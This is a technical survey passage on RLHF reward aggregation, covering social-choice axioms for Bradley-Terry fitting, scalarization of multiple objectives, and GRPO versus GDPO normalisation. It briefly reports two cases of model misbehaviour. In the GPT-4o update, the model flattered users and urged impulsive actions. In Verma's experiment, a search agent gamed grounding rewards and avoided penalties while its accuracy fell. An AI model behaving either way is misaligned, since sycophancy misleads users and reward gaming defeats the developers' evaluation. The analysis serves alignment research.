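| F | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

The two groups agree on only one pair of responses, F and G, where everyone prefers G. Yet the best fit, with θ at about (0.34, 0.19), gives F the higher reward.

The disputed pairs largely determine θ, because a large score gap in either direction greatly increases the loss when many judges disagree with it. F and G are so close that their scores hardly differ under any moderate θ, so the loss on that pair stays near 0.69, the value for a coin flip. Putting G above F would require the second weight to be more than twice the first. That change would barely reduce the loss on the unanimous pair and would add much more to the loss on the disputed ones. In the general proof, Ge and colleagues move the two responses ever closer together, so that the reduction shrinks to zero while the increase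 does not. One voter's vector in the published proof does not produce the ranking it should. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that this error can be corrected.

A gap of 0.002 would make almost no difference in training, but the same θ also scores responses outside the data. A new response with features (−2, 1) would score 1 with the majority and 2 with the minority, so everyone would prefer it to F, but the fitted reward gives it −0.48. The fitted θ is roughly 0.065 times the majority's weights minus 0.27 times the minority's, so the pooled reward counts the minority's criterion against a response.

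### Linearity or data coverage

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) tested whether the problem is the weighted sum's rigidity by allowing more flexible rewards. They interpret the judges as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide comparisons in methods like Constitutional AI, where a model judges responses against written rules. Unanimity is more plausible among a few principles than among thousands of people.

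Hollender and Kraiczy prove that rewards that are polynomials of the features can still violate Pareto optimality, whatever the limit on their degree. Neural networks with one hidden layer can too, for any fixed width of at least two and suitable bounds on the weights. The constructions use more responses as the reward becomes more flexible, with d(d + 1) + 2 responses for polynomials of degree d. Extra flexibility therefore helps on a given dataset, but the reward will still violate Pareto optimality on some larger one. They conjecture that this is also true of transformers of fixed size.

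They then return to linear rewards and change the data. A comparison depends only on the difference between two feature vectors, which has a direction and a length. If these differences cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length, the best-fitting linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, provided that at least two judges' weights point in different directions. Each judge's part of the loss then depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that judge's weights, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If θ gives a negative reward to a direction that everyone likes, tilting θ towards that direction without changing its length reduces its angle to every judge's weights. Every part of the loss falls, so the original θ was not optimal.

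The condition on length is necessary. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with two weighted judges in which Pareto optimality fails because the lengths vary with direction, even though the directions are uniform. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* describes uniform coverage as restoring "the axiomatic guarantees", but the full paper proves that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable here. If two groups have different weights, it requires the reward to jump from one group's weights to the other's as the split passes 50%, when a compromise may be better.

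Uneven data can also cause the problem without any restriction on the scores. Suppose half of the judges rank four responses J, K, M, L from best to worst, and half rank them M, L, J, K. Everyone prefers J to K and M to L, while the judges split evenly between J and L and between K and M. They compare J with L, K with M, and L with M each ten times as often as J with K, and never compare the other two pairs. Because the preference for M over L appears in far more comparisons than the preference for J over K, the best fit puts K about 1.7 points above J and predicts that only 15% of judges prefer J to K.

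| Form of the reward | Comparisons | Unanimous preferences | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free score for each response | All pairs equally often | Preserved | Can fail |
| Free score for each response | Uneven | Can fail | Can fail |
| Linear, polynomial or small network | All pairs equally often | Can fail | Can fail |
| Linear | All directions uniformly, equal lengths | Preserved | Can fail |

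Linearity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a Pareto violation. A restricted reward cannot fit every comparison, and the data determine which ones it gets wrong. The failure on majority rankings occurs in every row, so it has a different cause. The loss is summed over individual votes, which makes the margins of victory count as well as the winners.

To improve the data, developers can easily rescale differences to equal length, but covering every direction may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. In a feature space with thousands of dimensions, many directions may not correspond to any pair of responses that a model would write.

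Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often violations occur with real rankings. They took 2,000 AI-written statements on 500 political or social questions from a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements on one question. They used a general-purpose text model to represent each statement as 768 features. A linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which directly penalises the linear reward for each such preference it gets wrong, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%.

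The comparison shows that much better linear rewards existed for these rankings, so linearity alone cannot explain the 22.7%. But Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on the same rankings they used for fitting. With 768 adjustable weights, a reward that closely fits 2,000 statements may not fit new ones.

Ge and colleagues propose another alternative, which satisfies both axioms if each judge's ranking is linear. It fills the ranking from the top. At each place, it considers the responses that some θ could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of opponents that a response beats by majority vote. Some θ produces the resulting ranking, but the gaps between the rewards it assigns have no particular meaning.

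### A defence based on labelling practice

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well if it fails such basic axioms. They answer that developers rarely collect the kind of data that causes the failure. Labels are expensive, so usually only one person judges each pair. They prove that if every pair of responses to a prompt receives exactly one label, Bradley-Terry fitting satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. Condorcet consistency means that if one response beats every other by majority vote, it is ranked first.

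The proof relies on each pair having only one label, which makes every share 0% or 100%. A response's total wins then equal the number of opponents it beats, so the Borda count and the Copeland score agree. A response that wins all its comparisons has the most wins and receives the highest score.

However, each pair in this theorem has only one label, so the "majority" is a single judge. In the opening example, suppose a randomly chosen judge labels each pair. A wins both of its comparisons, and so ranks first in the fit, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses receive equal scores. The theorem holds every time because the fit always agrees with the labels, but A, which most people prefer to each alternative, ranks first in only 36% of cases.

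Whether every pair has a label depends on the dataset. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving every pair a label. If one person supplies the whole ranking, the fit can reproduce that person's order, but this is not evidence of what other people prefer. Many public datasets have only two responses per prompt, so for each prompt the theorem guarantees only that the fit agrees with a single label.

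The proof also treats each prompt separately and lets each response's score vary independently. A real reward model uses the same network for all prompts and learns from different people's labels on similar responses. If many prompts resembled the opening example, each labeled by randomly chosen judges, the network would tend to learn the pooled shares of 60%, 60% and 100%, and B would come first again.

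Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto optimality can still fail under their assumption, because the labels may form a cycle. They also call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling, and warn that it may disappear if developers collect several labels per pair. In that case, they propose replacing the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. Given complete rankings and free scores, this method satisfies both of Ge and colleagues' axioms, and it would put A first in the opening example.

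But the proposal treats a majority of 51% like one of 99%, so the size of the score gaps no longer reflects how many people agree. If the majority labels contain no cycle, the gaps also grow without limit unless developers add a penalty. The method therefore suits best-of-N sampling better than RLHF training. It also doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality with linear rewards. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear method based only on majority preferences can violate it.

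### Types of annotator

Developers might prefer to find the groups behind a disagreement and train a separate reward for each. Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information for this. Consider three populations:

- Half of the judges rank three responses A, B, C, and half rank them C, B, A.
- Half rank them B, A, C, and half rank them C, A, B.
- Everyone is indifferent and chooses at random.

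In all three populations, 50% of judges prefer the first response in every pair. The first population is polarised, and B is the natural compromise. In the second, the compromise is A, and the third needs no compromise. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the populations, because all three produce the same data on average. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that anonymous binary labels reveal the overall preference on each question, but not the differences in meaning behind a disagreement.

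Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying annotator types requires rankings of at least three responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a similar argument for collecting three-way choices. In the example, asking each judge for a full ranking would distinguish the first two populations. Recording which comparisons came from the same person would also work, if each person compared all three pairs.

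The limit also applies to reward models that output a distribution of scores. In all three populations, such a model would fit the data perfectly if it gave every response the same average score, whatever the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues' models can estimate a spread from richer data because they assume the scores of two responses vary independently. That assumption is false if the people who like one response dislike the other.

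## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and safe can train a separate reward model for each objective and combine the scores into one number, a step called scalarization. Linear scalarization uses a weighted sum:

combined score = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the score on objective i, and the weights are nonnegative and usually add up to one. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a weighted sum cannot reach some good compromises, whatever the weights, and that it lets a high helpfulness score offset a severe safety violation. Whether a compromise is out of reach is a question of geometry, but whether helpfulness should be able to offset a violation depends on what the developer values.

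### The Pareto front and the convex hull

Suppose a model can respond to a risky question in three ways:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Partial answer | 0.45 | 0.45 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. All three responses are on it, because in any pair, each response is better than the other on one objective.

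With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the full answer scores w, the refusal scores 1 − w, and the partial answer always scores 0.45. Since w and 1 − w add up to one, the larger of them is at least 0.5, so the partial answer never scores highest, even if the developer cares about both objectives equally.

On a graph with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, points with the same weighted sum form a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Increasing the sum moves the line outwards without changing its slope, and the last option it touches has the highest sum. That option always lies on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. The partial answer lies inside the hull, because the line from the full answer to the refusal passes through (0.5, 0.5). A response at (0.55, 0.55) would lie beyond that line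 and would have the highest sum for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

### Averages over random choices

A model can give different responses to the same prompt. If it chooses the full answer or the refusal with equal probability, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which dominate the partial answer's scores. So if only average scores matter, maximizing the weighted sum correctly rules out the partial answer.

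This argument holds in general for a single prompt. A model's average scores are the scores of its possible responses weighted by their probabilities, so the reachable averages fill the convex hull of those scores. Tasks with several steps are harder to analyse because early choices affect which situations come later, and researchers long assumed that the reachable set could have an irregular shape. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Their theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and discounting of later rewards, and it requires that the policy, the rule for choosing actions, can choose at random.

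One proof starts with how often a policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. Visits to a state must match arrivals there, so the possible frequencies are the solutions to a set of linear equations and inequalities. These solutions form a convex polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Average scores are weighted sums of the frequencies, so they form a convex polytope too.

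In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved the same for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They also showed that a policy is on the Pareto front exactly when it maximises the weighted sum for some set of positive weights. So if policies can randomise freely, the regions that Bao and colleagues describe as out of reach don't exist for average scores.

Choosing a particular point on the front is harder. In the example, the model always gives the full answer if w is above 0.5 and always refuses if w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two has the same score, so an algorithm might return any of them. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to a corner of the polytope.

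One proposed remedy is to add a strongly concave term to the reward, which favours spreading probability over several actions. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect. If the starting model gives full answers and refusals equally often and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, the trained model gives full answers 50% of the time with w = 0.5, 88% with w = 0.6 and 98% with w = 0.7. If the starting model gives full answers, partial answers and refusals equally often, the trained model still gives partial answers 23% of the time with w = 0.5, but they are not the most likely response at any w.

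### Where the objection returns

Each user receives a single response, not the average, and half the time the coin flip produces one with a safety score of zero. If every response must score at least 0.4 on both objectives, only the partial answer is acceptable.

A developer can combine the average scores or average the combined scores. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these scalarized expected return and expected scalarized return. They are identical for a weighted sum, but differ for a nonlinear rule such as taking the lower of the two scores:

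| Policy | Weighted sum (equal weights) | Minimum of the average scores | Average of the minimum scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the full answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between full answer and refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always the partial answer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The partial answer wins only in the last column, which reflects the quality of individual responses. A developer can train for the partial answer by replacing the weighted sum of each response's scores with their minimum. The rest of RLHF can stay the same because each response still has a single reward. Longer tasks are more complicated if the rule applies to totals. For example, an agent with a limit on total harm should act differently depending on how much harm it has already done. Peng, Tian and Fain handle this in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* by making decisions depend on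 the time and the rewards accumulated so far.

The convexity theorem also fails if policies cannot randomise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that randomly chosen medical treatment would be hard to explain. Lu and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies. Best-of-N sampling also makes a deterministic choice among the sampled responses. If it ranks them by a weighted sum, it will never choose the partial answer when the samples also include a full answer and a refusal.

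Sampling several responses can also make a policy's value nonlinear in its probabilities. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model for users who would pick the best of four responses, judged either by helpfulness or by harmlessness. With best-of-four sampling, the resulting models achieved better combinations of the two objectives than models trained on the ordinary weighted sum, but they did no better when evaluated on single responses. If a policy flips a coin between a full answer and a refusal, four samples have a 94% chance of including at least one full answer and the same chance of including at least one refusal. The policy therefore serves both kinds of user well, while a model that always gives the full answer serves only one.

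Neural networks add a further restriction, since a network of limited size may be unable to represent every mixture of two policies. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that guarantees for multi-objective training that assume convexity do not apply directly to the neural policies used in practice. A developer could restore convexity by training two models and choosing between them at random for each prompt, but would then have to run both. In a language-model experiment in *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026), weighted sums explored the front irregularly. The paper attributes this to the non-convexity of the training problem, but that does not show that no set of weights could reach the missing points. The training may have failed to find them.

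### Preferences that justify a weighted sum

A weighted sum may also be the wrong goal, however well it covers the front. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a weighted sum follows from three conditions on preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. His theorem is about people, but objectives can take their place:

- Each person ranks lotteries by the average of some utility.
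- The overall ranking also follows the average of some utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall ranking treats them as equal.

The overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. By the third condition, it depends only on the individual utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages their individual utilities and their overall utilities in the same proportions, and only a linear function plus a constant allows this for every mixture. If the overall ranking also respects unanimous preferences, the weights can all be positive.

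The theorem applies only to utilities, which are scores whose averages rank lotteries correctly. A Bradley-Terry reward reflects the log-odds of judges' choices, so it may not be a utility. If a developer prefers a guaranteed reward of 2 to an even chance of 0 or 4, which has the same average, the reward is not a utility for that developer.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the overall ranking might reasonably favour a coin flip. If only one of two people can receive a benefit, flipping a coin seems fairer than choosing one of them outright. But a weighted sum with equal weights ranks the coin flip and both outright choices the same. Safety goals often create the opposite problem, because a developer may prefer a guaranteed partial answer to a gamble that is better on average.

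The condition about shared indifference is much more demanding for objectives than for people. Suppose one objective measures only how detailed an answer is, and the other only whether its content is harmful. A developer might assign these values:

| | Harmless content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | −20 |
| Vague | 4 | −2 |

One lottery gives an even chance of a detailed harmless answer or a vague harmful one. Another gives an even chance of a detailed harmful answer or a vague harmless one. Both have a 50% chance of detail and a 50% chance of harm, so their average scores on each objective are the same. A weighted sum must therefore value them equally, but their average values are 4 and −8. Decision theorists call this requirement additive independence. It fails here because detail makes a harmless answer better and a harmful answer worse, an interaction of 24 points.

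Additive independence is therefore doubtful whenever helpfulness makes harm more serious. A better choice of objectives can sometimes restore it. For example, the safety score could measure the damage done, with 30 points for the detailed harmful answer and 6 for the vague one. Subtracting that score from the value of the detail would then give the values in the table (10 − 30 = −20 and 4 − 6 = −2).

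Harsanyi's first two conditions rest on the axioms of expected utility, including completeness, which requires that any two options can be ranked or judged equal. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, question completeness when objectives conflict, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. Their method lets judges label two options as incomparable and learns a separate utility for each objective.

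This makes training harder, because provably no model that behaves reasonably in extreme cases has a convex loss, for which any local minimum is the best possible fit. Judges should often answer "incomparable" when one option is much faster but much less safe than the other, whichever option that is. They should answer "equal" when the options match on both speed and safety. The probability of "incomparable" therefore tends to be high at both extremes and lower in the middle, which a convex loss cannot represent.

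Another axiom, continuity, implies that a small enough risk of catastrophe is worth taking for a slightly better answer. Bao and colleagues recommend constraints or a lexicographic order for hard priorities. A lexicographic order puts safety first and considers helpfulness only to break ties. But a model that followed it strictly would give up any amount of helpfulness for the smallest reduction in risk, and so would refuse almost everything that carried any risk. Continuity is therefore easier to defend than additive independence for ordinary risks.

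### Chebyshev and log-sum-exp scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization looks only at the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. It chooses the option that minimises

max over i of wᵢ·(zᵢ − fᵢ)

where zᵢ is an ideal score on objective i, usually at or slightly above the best achievable one. With an ideal of 1 on both objectives and equal weights, the full answer and the refusal each have a largest shortfall of 0.5, while the partial answer's is 0.275. The partial answer wins if the developer applies the rule to each response. If the developer applies it to average scores, the coin flip wins with 0.25.

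Qiu and colleagues show that Chebyshev scalarization can reach the whole Pareto front, even if policies are deterministic. It also offers better control over mixtures. If the model may mix full answers and refusals, and the developer applies Chebyshev scalarization to average scores, a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness produces 70% full answers, whereas a weighted sum with the same weight produces 100%.

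However, the rule can rank an improved answer no higher than the original. For example, raising the partial answer's safety score from 0.45 to 0.6 without changing its helpfulness would leave its largest shortfall at 0.275. A weighted sum with positive weights would always rank the improved answer higher.

The log-sum-exp version, also called smooth Chebyshev, avoids these ties by counting every shortfall:

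μ · log( Σ exp( wᵢ·(zᵢ − fᵢ)/μ ) )

*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this smooth version approaches the Chebyshev rule as the setting μ shrinks towards zero. As μ grows, its ranking in this example approaches that of a weighted sum with the same weights on both objectives. With equal weights, it selects the partial answer only when μ is below about 1.24, so a developer who sets μ too high loses the advantage over a weighted sum.

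*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the average scores of policies that satisfy given safety constraints also form a convex polytope, and that log-sum-exp scalarization covers its whole Pareto front. A weighted sum could also reach the whole front because the set is convex, so the main benefit of log-sum-exp scalarization is control over which point training selects.

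Rules that apply to averages are also harder to optimise. Suppose a developer estimates the minimum of the coin flip's average scores from two sampled responses. Half the time, the samples are one full answer and one refusal, and the estimate is 0.5. Otherwise the two responses are the same and the estimate is 0. The mean estimate is therefore 0.25, but the true value is 0.5. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this kind of bias made earlier methods need many more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning. Its corrected estimator restores the usual rate, at which halving the error takes about four times as many samples. A weighted sum has no such bias, because averaging the scores before or after weighting and adding them gives the same result.

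### Experiments with nonlinear methods

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained language models with nine scalarization methods, including a weighted sum and log-sum-exp. In one test, the models solved mathematics problems and received rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak under eight of the nine methods. On Qwen3-1.7B, one objective clearly declined while another improved only under the weighted sum, where accuracy fell by 20 points.

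Nonlinear scalarization therefore helped on one model but did not prevent the problem on the others. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, keeps the weighted sum but raises an objective's weight when training no longer favours it enough. On Qwen3-1.7B, COVER lost only 4 points and reached the highest final accuracy, 65%. On the Qwen2.5 base model, log-sum-exp finished at 44% against COVER's 42%, but its responses were at least three times as long.

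Lu and Jiang also trained that base model on accuracy alone. It reached 53.5%, against 35.9% with a weighted sum of all three rewards, so most of the loss came from combining the objectives. They prove that, in a small training step, an objective's average score changes in proportion to its covariance with the combined score. For a weighted sum, this covariance is

w₁·Cov(fₘ, f₁) + w₂·Cov(fₘ, f₂) + …

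An objective m with a positive weight can therefore get worse if responses that do well on it tend to do badly on the others. This rule did not explain the decline in accuracy, because the covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also stall near solutions that favour the easier objectives.

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested log-sum-exp on simulated city-planning problems. The researchers describe it as more robust than weighted sums when the Pareto front is not convex, but it performed poorly when the front also had gaps. In one problem, an objective gave no reward until production exceeded a threshold. The trained agent often produced too little to reach it, wasting resources.

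On other tasks, a nonlinear method has little to gain. *Harmony Harness* (2026) searched for better harnesses, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. On one coding benchmark, a single harness was best on both objectives by the end of the search, so any positive weights would have selected it. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) used generative models to search for good designs, and the four scalarizations, linear and nonlinear, reached fronts of the same quality.

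*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but computes it later in each training step. On simulated control tasks, the objectives pulled the model in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps, and adding their signals early shrank the combined signal by 60% to 65%. The paper's method limits the update for each objective separately before weighting and adding them. It found better fronts than earlier methods, including some that trained a separate network for each trade-off. The limiting step is nonlinear, but the result still suggests that weighted sums often miss good trade-offs because of how developers train with them, even when suitable weights exist.

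## Weighted sums of rewards in training

How much each reward in a weighted sum influences training depends on both its weight and how widely it varies between responses. Suppose a developer adds two independent rewards with equal weights, and their standard deviations are 5 and 0.5. The variance of the sum is 25 + 0.25, so the first reward accounts for 99% of it. If both rewards follow bell curves, the sum ranks two random responses in the same order as the first reward 97% of the time, but in the same order as the second only 53% of the time.

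A reward's spread need not reflect its importance. Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, so the scores spread out when judges agree and bunch together when they disagree. The range of an automatic check is whatever its programmer chose. In a tool-use experiment in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3, while the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives the rewards the same spread, which in the first example means using weights of 0.2 and 2. But the spreads change during training as the model's responses change.

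### Compensation between objectives

Matching the scales doesn't stop a high score on one objective from making up for a low score on another. Suppose two responses have these rewards, measured from a reference response that scores 0 on both objectives:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | −2 | 4 | 2 | −2.15 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.95 |

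The plain sum is higher for the risky response than for the balanced one, although 88% of judges would consider the risky response less safe than the reference. Optimising the RLHF objective with β = 1 would multiply the odds of the risky response relative to the balanced one by about 2.7.

The last column sums log σ(score) over the objectives, which reverses the choice. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule from the probability that a response is good on every objective. A response counts as good on an objective there if a judge prefers it to the reference, which under Bradley-Terry happens with probability σ(score). The risky response is safe with probability 12% and helpful with probability 98%. If the two judgements are independent, it is both with probability about 12%, the product of the two. For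 the balanced response, each probability is 62% and the product is 39%.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-sigmoid rule ranks responses by the probability that they are safe and helpful. It acts like a logical "and" because one factor near zero keeps the product near zero. Helpfulness adds at most 0 to the total, so it could not raise the risky response above −2.13. One more point of helpfulness would add only 0.01, while one more point of safety would add 0.81.

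The rule is still additively separable but no longer linear in the rewards. It also still permits some compensation. The risky response would beat a safer one that scored −1.5 on safety and −1 on helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues assume the judgements are independent because, as they acknowledge, separate reward models cannot reveal interactions between them. If judges who find a response unsafe also tend to find it unhelpful, the product is too low. The method also needs a reference for each prompt, because Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point. In a test with one reward, using 0 as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the reward unchanged.

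In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, and counted the responses that beat the starting model's median on both. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums at every strength of the KL penalty. It also did better in best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training, so the gain cannot come only from easier optimisation. The advantage grew when training moved the model far from its starting point. The paper attributes this growth to the rule's second effect, removing most of the incentive to pursue very high scores that reflect errors in the reward model.

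### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on a model update, explains that developers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which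 had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Offline tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy.

In this case, favourable tests of separate changes did not guarantee a good combined model, but that doesn't show the effects were non-additive. If each of three changes raised sycophancy by 2 points on some scale, and people only noticed increases of at least 5, each change would seem harmless alone. People would notice the combined increase of 6 even though the effects added exactly.

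An additive reward with poor weights could also explain the result. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a candid one, and the ratings reward scores it 1.5 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the ratings reward a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer's total is 0.25 points lower. Raising the second weight to 0.8 makes it 0.2 points higher. If both answers start equally likely and β = 0.1, the target probability of the flattering answer rises from 8% to 88%. The reward is an exact weighted sum in both cases, but behaviour changes abruptly because probabilities depend exponentially on the reward.

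To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to train a model with every combination of the changes (eight models for three changes) and measure sycophancy in each. OpenAI reports neither this comparison nor the reward weights. Among other remedies, it planned to add sycophancy tests before deployment and let behavioural problems block a launch. Testing the combined model would help under any of these explanations.

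### Normalising each reward separately

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which rescales rewards automatically. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Developers usually add multiple rewards together before normalising, so the reward with the largest spread still dominates the advantage.

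Dividing the total by its standard deviation can also hide how much better one response is than the other. Suppose each group has two responses, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second instead earns both, the advantages stay the same. Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), which normalises each reward separately before adding them. The advantages in the second case then become −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO finally rescales all advantages in the batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

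Normalising the total can also amplify trivial differences when two rewards nearly cancel. For example, one response might score 1 and 0 on two rewards, while another scores 0 and 0.98. Their totals differ by only 0.02, but GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) cites such amplified noise as a reason to use GDPO, which would give both responses an advantage of zero.

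*BalCapRL* (2026) also objects to normalising the total because any two responses with the same weighted sum receive the same advantage, however differently they trade off the objectives. But a weighted sum is supposed to treat such responses as equal, so this is a problem only if the weights are wrong. GDPO does not entirely avoid the issue. Within a group, it computes a weighted sum with each reward's weight divided by that reward's standard deviation, so high scores can still compensate for low ones. In a group containing only the risky and the balanced response, GDPO would produce a tie, because each response is better on one objective.

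In the tool-use experiment, Liu and colleagues averaged results over five runs. Switching from GRPO to GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 1.7 points and correct formatting by 0.6 points. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and the smaller model never learned the format. One possible reason is that groups whose responses differed only in formatting then had much smaller advantages than groups whose responses differed in correctness.

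They also trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and equally accurate in 1.

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, used GDPO to train an image model on two rewards, one for following the prompt and one for general appeal. Training on appeal alone reduced the prompt-following score by 1.1%, and training on prompt-following alone reduced the appeal score by 2.5%. Training on both raised the prompt-following score by 10.5% and the appeal score by 3.5%.

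### Gates and vetoes

Adjusting the weights may do little when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

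They then added a gate that gave short answers the length reward only if they were also correct. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both earn 1 point. With the gate, the short wrong answer earns 0, the long correct answer earns 1, and a short correct answer earns 2. The interaction between brevity and correctness is then 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which no choice of weights in a plain sum could produce.

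| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with the gate was the only combination that improved on the original model's accuracy. Gated training allowed more long answers, which may have helped with hard problems. But GRPO with the gate allowed more long answers than GDPO with the gate and was less accurate, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

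*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a clearer failure of a plain sum. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The model received rewards for correct answers and for grounding them in the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive, repeated and malformed searches. Between about step 500 and step 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model could collect the grounding reward and avoid the penalties without finding the right answer. Many of the project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

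To fix this, Verma multiplied the four other terms by F·σ(F), where F measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. This factor is 0 when F is 0, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when F is 1. According to Verma, the factor stopped the model from raising its reward by getting worse at the task, and training without it gave worse results. Training on correctness alone collapsed after about 600 steps, so removing the four other terms would not have solved the problem. If a model almost never answers correctly, however, the factor stays near zero and the model learns almost nothing from the other terms.

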